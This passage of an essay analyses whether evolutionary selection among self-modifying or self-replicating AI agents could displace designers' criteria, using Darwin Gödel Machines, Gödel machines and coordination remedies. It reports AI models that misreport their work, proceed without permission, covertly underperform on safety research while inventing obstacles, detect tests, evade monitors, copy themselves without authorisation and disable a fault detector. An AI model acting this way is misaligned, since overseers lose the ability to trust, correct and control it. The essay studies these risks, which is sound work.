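The PNAS paper offers such a reason, at least for AI that people are trying to remove. Any imperfect means of control favours whatever evades it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Suppose one in 10,000 copies of an unwanted agent can hide from a clean-up program. The program removes 99% of ordinary copies and 50% of those that can hide, and the survivors then multiply until the population returns to its original size. The proportion that can hide rises to 0.5% after one round, 20% after two and 93% after three.

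Boudry agrees that this would make feral AI very hard to eradicate. He expects a long contest, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a truly catastrophic outcome. He adds that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. But most computer viruses don't evolve by themselves, as he and Friederich mention in their paper, so their record is limited evidence about AI that does.

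### Two OpenAI models

OpenAI's cancellation of a model release in September 2026 gives some idea of how well developers can select for good behaviour. The model, GPT-6.1 Astra, had been due out in October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, a Reuters story published by CNA, reports that the model fell short in alignment tests, which assess whether a system follows human intent. It deceived people more than its predecessor had, sometimes by not accurately disclosing what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking for permission.

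This is roughly what Boudry and Friederich would predict. Like a breeder, OpenAI noticed an unwanted trait and held the model back, in a very competitive market. But the reason the model fell short fits the other side's argument. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the new model was less "lazy" when a task became difficult. OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. Müller and colleagues had warned of such a trade-off between utility and controllability almost three months earlier.

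OpenAI had apparently dealt with a similar problem in the previous model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. Developers can evidently reduce a trait greatly in one generation if they can measure it.

Yet Mint also reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain in a simulation. Then GPT-6.1 Astra overstepped its permissions again. The tests differed, so their results aren't directly comparable, but they are consistent with the worry that developers change models' behaviour in the situations they test and have less effect on it elsewhere.

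A model can also influence later models even if its release is cancelled. Its maker can still reuse the training data, methods and code, all of which count as inheritance in Hendrycks's account.

The second event concerns GPT-6 Astra itself. In November OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, which reports that the model sometimes did worse work on safety research and didn't admit it. Employees had noticed it giving up on solutions that worked and making up obstacles. OpenAI then compared performance on matched coding tasks with different stated purposes. The model completed about 16% of the graded items when the purpose was to make AI more capable and about 10% when it was to make AI safer. GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no difference. OpenAI's automated monitors missed most of this behaviour.

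Developers can't select against a tendency to self-propagate if they don't detect it, and detection may become harder. According to the news outlet Transformer, GPT-6 Astra can detect when somebody is testing it, which makes good results less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* acknowledges that models of this class could evade the monitors that read their written reasoning, although the evidence comes mostly from tests that instructed them to do so. In OpenAI's overall alignment tests, GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions.

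The underperformance isn't evidence that natural selection favours such behaviour. It grew during reinforcement learning, for reasons OpenAI couldn't identify, and there is no sign that it led anyone to copy the model more. It doesn't look much like selfishness either, since the model did worse when it had ethical doubts about the work, and OpenAI thinks openly refusing many of the tasks would arguably have been right. The case does show that a large developer's routine monitoring can miss a change in how hard a model tries. People found this change by watching the model work and then making a careful comparison.

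### When the agents choose what to breed for

Under free revision, people still own the computers but lose the breeder's power to choose which agents the search keeps and copies, because the agents' own criteria determine that. The closest of Boudry and Friederich's examples is the house cat, which people feed and shelter but which picks its own mates. Boudry counts the Darwin Gödel Machine as breeding because people set its benchmarks. If its agents could replace those benchmarks with their own, his reason would no longer apply. The distinction between breeding and blind selection therefore implies that free revision adds risk. None of these authors draws this inference about interestingness criteria, and it has several weak points.

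Boudry and Friederich argue that if AI systems improved themselves, they would plan their own evolution, so selection would be no more blind than selective breeding by humans. They question why a superintelligent AI would submit to a bumbling process that it could direct.

This seems right for a single agent, or for a group that has agreed on a standard. It is less convincing for a population whose members disagree, because each agent may choose its own children carefully without any agent choosing which lineages spread. In the archive where agents judged one another's children, every judge chose deliberately, but the lineage that favoured its own planning tool still took over.

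This differs from dog breeding by many breeders with different tastes, because agents in the archive inherit their breeders' tastes and become breeders themselves. Foresight would prevent such a takeover only if the agents could see it coming, cared about it and managed to act together.

Removing the breeder does not make agents selfish in any alarming sense. The preference that spread through the archive was for a tool. Agents that grab resources or resist deletion have an advantage only where such behaviour is possible and gets them more computing time. It may get them no extra time in a sealed system with a fixed budget and an engineer who can switch the system off.

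The language model that writes the agents also matters. When agents in *Hyperagents* could rewrite the rule for choosing parents, they kept using the designers' scores, probably because of how the model had been trained. If the same human-trained model writes every new agent, it can reintroduce its tendencies in each generation, including the domesticated ones. This protection against selection for self-propagation is weaker where agents can retrain the model, as in *RSI-Env*.

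Boudry thinks a drive for dominance would take thousands of generations of blind selection to evolve, unless somebody programs it in. By comparison, the Darwin Gödel Machine ran for 80 iterations. Szathmáry's institute replies that AI could evolve much faster than organisms, because it can pass on what it has learned and improve by design rather than by chance mutation. But deliberate edits can remove a harmful trait as quickly as they introduce one, so speed alone doesn't favour either side.

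Agents that revise their criteria inside someone's data centre are not feral by Boudry and Friederich's definition, which requires them to copy themselves without human supervision. Müller and colleagues cite two recent studies as signs that such copying is becoming possible. In one, AI systems replicated themselves without explicit prompting. In the other, they made unauthorised copies of themselves by exploiting weaknesses in the host computers. Müller and colleagues say that this self-replication isn't yet a result of evolution, but that it could allow a move to an ecosystem scenario.

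Evolution needs variation as well as copying, because exact copies give selection nothing new to act on. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) reports that a language model can produce offspring with heritable variation if its environment supplies the means to run and train them, much as a cell does for a virus. However, a lineage that copied itself perfectly stopped evolving. Agents that rewrite their own criteria would supply this variation. An agent that could also copy itself onto other people's machines would come close to meeting the condition under which Boudry and Friederich share Hendrycks's fears.

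It is hard to say exactly where breeding ends. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but want it turned into measurable thresholds, so that regulators can tell when a deployed system has become evolvable enough to need controls. They would assess the whole system around an agent, not just the model. If an agent can freely revise its own search criterion, such an assessment could record who can change the criterion, who can make copies and who can stop them, since an agent might gain one of these powers long before the others.

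### A stronger claim about self-maintaining AI

Forrest Landry, a philosopher, and Remmelt Ellen, who organises AI safety research, argue that any AI able to maintain itself by producing its own parts and energy will eventually change its surroundings to suit the needs of its hardware, whatever its makers intended. They call this substrate-needs convergence.

The argument applies even without competing companies or separate agents, because a self-maintaining AI would itself consist of many parts that wear out, get replaced and change. Changes that help parts to last or spread would accumulate. To prevent this, the system would have to detect and correct the effects of those changes, including effects that work through the outside world. Landry and Ellen think no control system could model these effects completely. They expect the process to end in human extinction, partly because machines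 do well in conditions that would kill living things.

One objection is that correction can work without being complete. The criterion that gave its carriers 20% more copies couldn't spread from a low share if more than one copy in six reverted to the original. Similarly, selection among the cells of a body favours those that divide without restraint, which is how cancer starts, yet large animals usually hold it in check for decades. A self-maintaining AI could compare its software with protected reference copies, although its physical side effects would be much harder to control. Landry and Ellen may be right that perfect control is impossible, but their conclusion also requires control to be too weak to keep harmful variants rare. That depends on rates of change and correction that nobody has measured.

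## Conditions under which designers' criteria stay in force

Nobody has measured those rates for AI as a whole, but in a single search, several conditions would prevent persistence from displacing the designers' criteria, or at least delay it. Some of these conditions only stop selection and don't protect what the designers wanted.

### Proof by the current goal

Designers could let an agent change its goal only after it proves that the change is an improvement by its current goal. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a theoretical program that works this way. The program starts with a utility function u, typically the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life, and axioms describing u, its hardware, its own code and whatever its designers know about its surroundings.

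1. One part of the program acts in the world, using the current code.
2. Another part searches systematically for replacement code, together with a proof that switching to it is worthwhile.
3. When the search finds such a proof, the program runs the replacement, which may rewrite anything, including the proof search.

The proof has to establish that

u(switch now) > u(keep the current code and go on searching)

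The right-hand side includes any better replacement the program might find later, so the inequality fails if waiting would be better. The left-hand side includes the effects of all the changes the new code will make, so a replacement that did well at first but led to damaging rewrites later would not pass.

The program may change its utility function, but only if it can prove that the new function is better according to the old one. This rules out the trick in Menezes's sliding puzzle, because the old function scores solving the puzzle higher than replacing the function. A new function that always led to the same choices but took less time to compute might be allowed.

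Because the machine needs proof before it changes itself, it must ignore every improvement it can't prove. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and a real machine would also run out of time and memory while searching for proofs. For agents built on language models, whose behaviour nobody can derive from axioms, requiring proof would probably block almost every change.

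Proof also protects the goal exactly as written, including any mistakes in it. Schmidhuber mentions environments where the highest reward comes from repeating one action forever. In such environments, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof search. It may also try to stay running, because running longer can bring more reward. Persistence would then be a means to the stated objective, and the machine would give it up wherever the two conflicted.

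The guarantee covers one machine, and Schmidhuber doesn't discuss what happens in a population of Gödel machines with different goals. None of them will abandon its goal for a worse one, so copies inherit goals almost perfectly, as selection requires. If one goal leads its holders to make more copies, it will spread even if no machine revises its goal. The proof requirement therefore keeps the designers' criterion in force only if all the machines start with it or don't compete.

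### Testing changes instead of proving them

Self-modifying systems that people have built test their changes. Schmidhuber's earlier success-story algorithm periodically undoes any self-modification that hasn't been followed by a lasting rise in the rate of reward. Schmidhuber concedes that this only measures usefulness and doesn't necessarily lead to provably optimal changes. The Darwin Gödel Machine, named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, tests changes on a benchmark instead of requiring a proof.

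One loss is certainty about each change. Suppose a test wrongly approves a useless change 5% of the time. After 80 useless proposals, the chance that at least one has been approved is 1 − 0.95⁸⁰, or 98%. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) propose a fixed limit on the risk of such errors across the whole run. With a 5% limit, the system could allow a 2.5% risk on the first change, 1.25% on the second, and so on, halving each time. The total never exceeds 5%, however long the run. But the tenth change then has to pass a test that a useless change would pass only once in about 20,000 attempts, so the system either tests for much longer or rejects real improvements.

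This bound depends on valid tests, which are hard to maintain when the agent can keep widening its own options. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) shows that a better validation score isn't enough unless the range of agents the system can turn into stays limited relative to the data. For example, if a test has 20 yes-or-no questions, one set of random answers has about a one in a million chance of being perfect. An agent that can try a million sets has a better than even chance of finding a perfect one without learning anything.

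Even an error-free coding test covers less than a proof, because it measures only how well the successor codes now. A proof in terms of the current goal covers everything the successor will do later, including its later rewrites. A successor could solve exactly the same tasks as its parent but have a different criterion for what is interesting, and the test would give both the same score.

### Too little inheritance or too little time

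Selection among criteria also fails if children don't keep their parents' criteria, as could happen with the drastic redesigns that Harris expects. How much survives an edit seems to depend on what the editor is trying to fix, judging by an experiment in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*. A small language model revised its own instructions after seeing one of its mistakes. When the experimenters had planted faulty rules in the instructions, the model mostly edited a rule it suspected, and 24 of 28 revisions left an unrelated line about answer length and format unchanged. Without planted faults, the model usually rewrote everything, and only 9 of 27 revisions left that line unchanged.

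If that line had been a search criterion that gave its carriers 20% more copies, a loss of one in six would have stopped it from spreading. The loss in the first case, one in seven, is just below that. In the second case, the criterion would have needed to triple its carriers' copies to make up for the losses. These comparisons somewhat overstate the loss, because a reworded line can keep its meaning.

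Short runs have a similar effect, because luck then matters more than small advantages. Biologists call changes due to luck "drift". For example, an archive might start with ten agents, one of which has an unusual criterion. The outer loop adds 80 children, about as many as the Darwin Gödel Machine attempted, and picks each parent at random from the whole archive. Each child inherits its parent's criterion. The unusual criterion brings no advantage, so its average final share is still 10%. But in one run out of ten, its original carrier is never picked as a parent and the share falls to 1%, while in about one run out of eight the share at least doubles.

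If its carriers have a 20% better chance of being picked, the average final share rises only to about 14%. Luck alone typically moves the share by eight or nine points, so it would take dozens of runs to be sure the advantage existed.

An archive that never deletes anything slows selection further, because old agents keep being picked as parents. When each generation replaced the last, a criterion with a 20% advantage went from a 1% share to half the population in 26 generations. An archive that keeps every agent and, apart from that advantage, picks parents at random would have to grow to nearly 20 billion times its original size before the same criterion reached half. (If each carrier is 1.2 times as likely to be picked as each other agent, the ratio of carriers to others rises only as the fifth root of the number of others.) Rules that prefer agents with few children speed this up by picking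 newer agents more often. A rule that always picked the newest agent would remove the delay.

Inheritance in the Darwin Gödel Machine was fairly strong, at least for test scores. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* estimates that when one parent scored ten points higher than another on SWE-bench, its children scored about 6.5 points higher on average. The shortness of the run is therefore a better reason than weak inheritance to expect little selection among any criteria the agents might have had.

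Neither condition keeps the designers' criterion in force. If every child's criterion is new, the search follows the criteria the language model tends to write. If drift dominates, the search follows whichever criterion spreads by chance. Both conditions weaken as projects grow, because small advantages have time to accumulate when a company runs millions of agents for years.

### Agents that edit on purpose

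An agent writes its child with some purpose in mind, whereas mutations arise regardless of what an organism needs. If agents keep rewriting children to suit their present goals, they could restore a criterion faster than selection removes it. In the earlier example, a criterion that a model wrote into 5% of children took over despite a small disadvantage.

*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (October 2026) used the public logs of the Darwin Gödel Machine to test whether agents can aim their edits that well. For most edits, the system chose one of the parent agent's failed tasks at random, and a separate reasoning model read the record of the failure and proposed an improvement. If the failure guided the edit, the child agent should have been more likely to solve that task than the parent's other failed tasks.

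Of 145 edits, 12 fixed the failure that had prompted them, fewer than the 16.4 expected if the choice of failure made no difference. The study was large enough to have an 89% chance of detecting an eight-point advantage. Three failures from two software projects led to the same proposal, to let the agent change a range of lines instead of rewriting whole files.

That proposal is sensible, and the test can't rule out that an edit is a useful general improvement. The reasoning model had instructions to suggest such improvements, and one that helped with every task equally would look undirected by this measure. But the edits weren't reliably helpful. In the main SWE-bench run, a typical edit fixed about seven of the 58 tasks and broke about six, and the average gain was 1.1 percentage points.

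The study then simulated the system with edits that helped and harmed equally on average. The table compares the best score in the real SWE-bench runs with the median best score in the simulations.

| Version | Real run | Simulated with aimless edits |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50% | 51% |
| The first agent edits all the others | 39% | 44% |
| No archive, always edit the latest agent | 23% | 24% |

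Selection among aimless edits is therefore enough to explain the rise in scores, but the simulation used measurements from the same runs and doesn't prove that this is what happened. The agents' purposes may not outweigh selection, at least in this system.

Editors fix a problem more often when they see it directly. In the experiment with written instructions, the model saw a question it had got wrong and the correct answer. Without planted faults, its revisions fixed that question 52% of the time, compared with 27% for its other mistakes. Yet the average score on all 180 questions fell by 19 percentage points, largely because many revisions also changed the line about length and format. In a second study, the experimenters put that line where the model couldn't edit it, and comparable revisions lowered the average score by a point or less. Other details had changed too, so protecting the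 line may not explain the whole improvement.

In the experiment with planted faults, one faulty rule told the model to write counts in words, so it answered "five" where the correct answer was "5". In 12 cases the model saw such a mistake and revised its instructions, but it never fixed the problem, and in two cases it stated the rule more firmly. In half of the cases it concluded that it had failed to follow the rule, when following the rule had caused the mistake. An agent that treats its current criterion as correct can entrench a bad criterion as well as a good one.

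Agents that edit their search criteria purposefully defend whatever they currently want. This helps the designers only while the agents still want what the designers wanted. After that, careful agents will defend the wrong criterion, and the better they are at editing, the harder it will be to replace.

### A test that agents can't change

Designers can avoid relying on agents' purposes by using a test that the agents cannot influence. Harris advises allocating resources to programs according to their performance on well-defined computational tasks, with no human judgement involved. If programs gain no resources by persuading people, selection no longer favours those that deceive people.

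The advice is sound, but it works only if deception brings no benefit at all, because Harris's theorem applies to small benefits too. Even if a benchmark decides which agents reproduce within a run, managers may read the agents' reports to decide which runs to continue. Agents would then still benefit from deceiving people, though less often.

Harris acknowledges that programs may still game an automated test, as the agent that disabled its fault detector did. Ofria eventually avoided such tricks by directly measuring what gave his organisms their advantage, but a benchmark is nearly always a stand-in for something else.

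When a test is fixed, as *Hyperagents* does by keeping its evaluator outside its agents' reach, the test stays in force but the agents' criterion for what is interesting can still change. Suppose two criteria lead to equally good scores, but agents with the first produce children that fail less often. The first criterion will spread even though the test doesn't favor it. The same thing happens on a larger scale when a benchmark becomes so easy that most agents score near the top. Scores then hardly affect which agents reproduce, and differences in running cost or reliability matter more.

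Requiring a criterion to prove useful on a fixed set of tasks also limits the search, because the criterion can't lead to anything the tasks don't reward. EvoAbstract's fixed list, for example, gave no credit for new theorems. EURISKO had no such list, but *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repeats an old criticism that EURISKO relied on its user instead. A human judge can recognise something nobody had listed, and following Harris's advice means giving that up.

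*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* proposes a compromise between fixed criteria and unrestricted revision, because fixed criteria leave self-improving systems open to saturated benchmarks, biased judges and reward hacking. Its check on new evaluators works where independent answers exist, but nobody has such answers for a question like which unexplored branch of mathematics deserves a thousand hours of computing.

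Designers could instead use the test as a minimum standard and let agents that pass it pursue whatever they like. This restores some freedom, but the argument about persistence then applies again to all the agents that pass. Leaving more room for unforeseen discoveries also leaves more room for criteria that are merely good at spreading. This trade-off is an inference, and I know of no experiment that measures how strong it is.

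### Removing the competition

The remaining possibility is to stop variants from competing at all. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known case for this in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He argues that evolution might keep producing complex and intelligent beings while gradually eliminating every kind we would care about. Under certain conditions, he argues, the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy that changes which kinds have the advantage. This would require a singleton, his term for a world order with a single decision-making power at the top.

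Such a power could use a tax instead of a ban. In the earlier example, one lineage earns 0.9 to its rival's 1 because it has people check its work, so a tax of more than 10% on the rival's earnings would reverse the advantage. The policy has to apply everywhere, because the rival would still win if it could move somewhere without the tax. Hendrycks agrees that natural selection depends on competition and that coordination could thwart it, but calls the coordination required unprecedented.

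In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi considers how competition could bring about futures that almost nobody would have chosen, using the rise of farming as a historical example. Early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people per area of land, so farming societies won the fights over territory. A world government could prevent such an outcome, but Assadi questions whether a single power is the only solution. Strong agreements among many powers could also prevent it, as could a strong advantage for defenders, because a community that nobody can conquer can ignore what makes its neighbours powerful.

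Each of these has a counterpart in a search by AI agents, though the comparison is not Assadi's. A single operator who controls all the computers is like a world government. Several companies could agree not to copy agents that have rewritten their criteria. A fixed allowance of computing for each lineage, which no other lineage can take, would work like a defensive advantage. *SelfSearch* already comes close to this, since each of its lineages has exactly one successor per generation. But an allowance doesn't prevent competition within a lineage that can run many copies.

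Assadi shows how to turn these possibilities into a rough lower bound on the risk. If competition decides the future whenever all three safeguards are missing, the risk is at least the chance that all three are missing. For example, if the chance of no world government is 50%, the chance of no strong agreements given that is 60%, and the chance of no defensive advantage given both is 70%, the risk is at least 21%. These figures are illustrative, but the result is small only if at least one safeguard is very likely.

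Competition may also have too little time to displace the designers' criteria. Assadi observes that when technology changes quickly, the practices that suit one period may stop being useful before they spread everywhere. The same could be true of agents whose language model is replaced every few months, because a criterion that did well with the old model may not help with the new one. Assadi thinks this protection would end if technological progress slowed.

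AI could make control easier as well as harder. People's values change partly because people die and their successors disagree with them, but an AI system doesn't have to age. Its operators could store its goals with error correction and, if the goals drifted anyway, reset the system to an earlier state. For a population of agents, the operators would keep a protected copy of the original criterion and compare the agents with it. This works as long as somebody outside the population controls the comparison.

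Assadi warns that trying to stop competition from eroding our values may be hopeless, or may increase other risks. A central authority strong enough to keep every criterion in force would also preserve its own mistakes, and no rival would be left to show that another criterion worked better. The stakes are much lower within one company's project, because the operator can stop the run, compare the results with those of a run that used a different criterion, and start again. The operator loses that option once other people are running copies of the agents.
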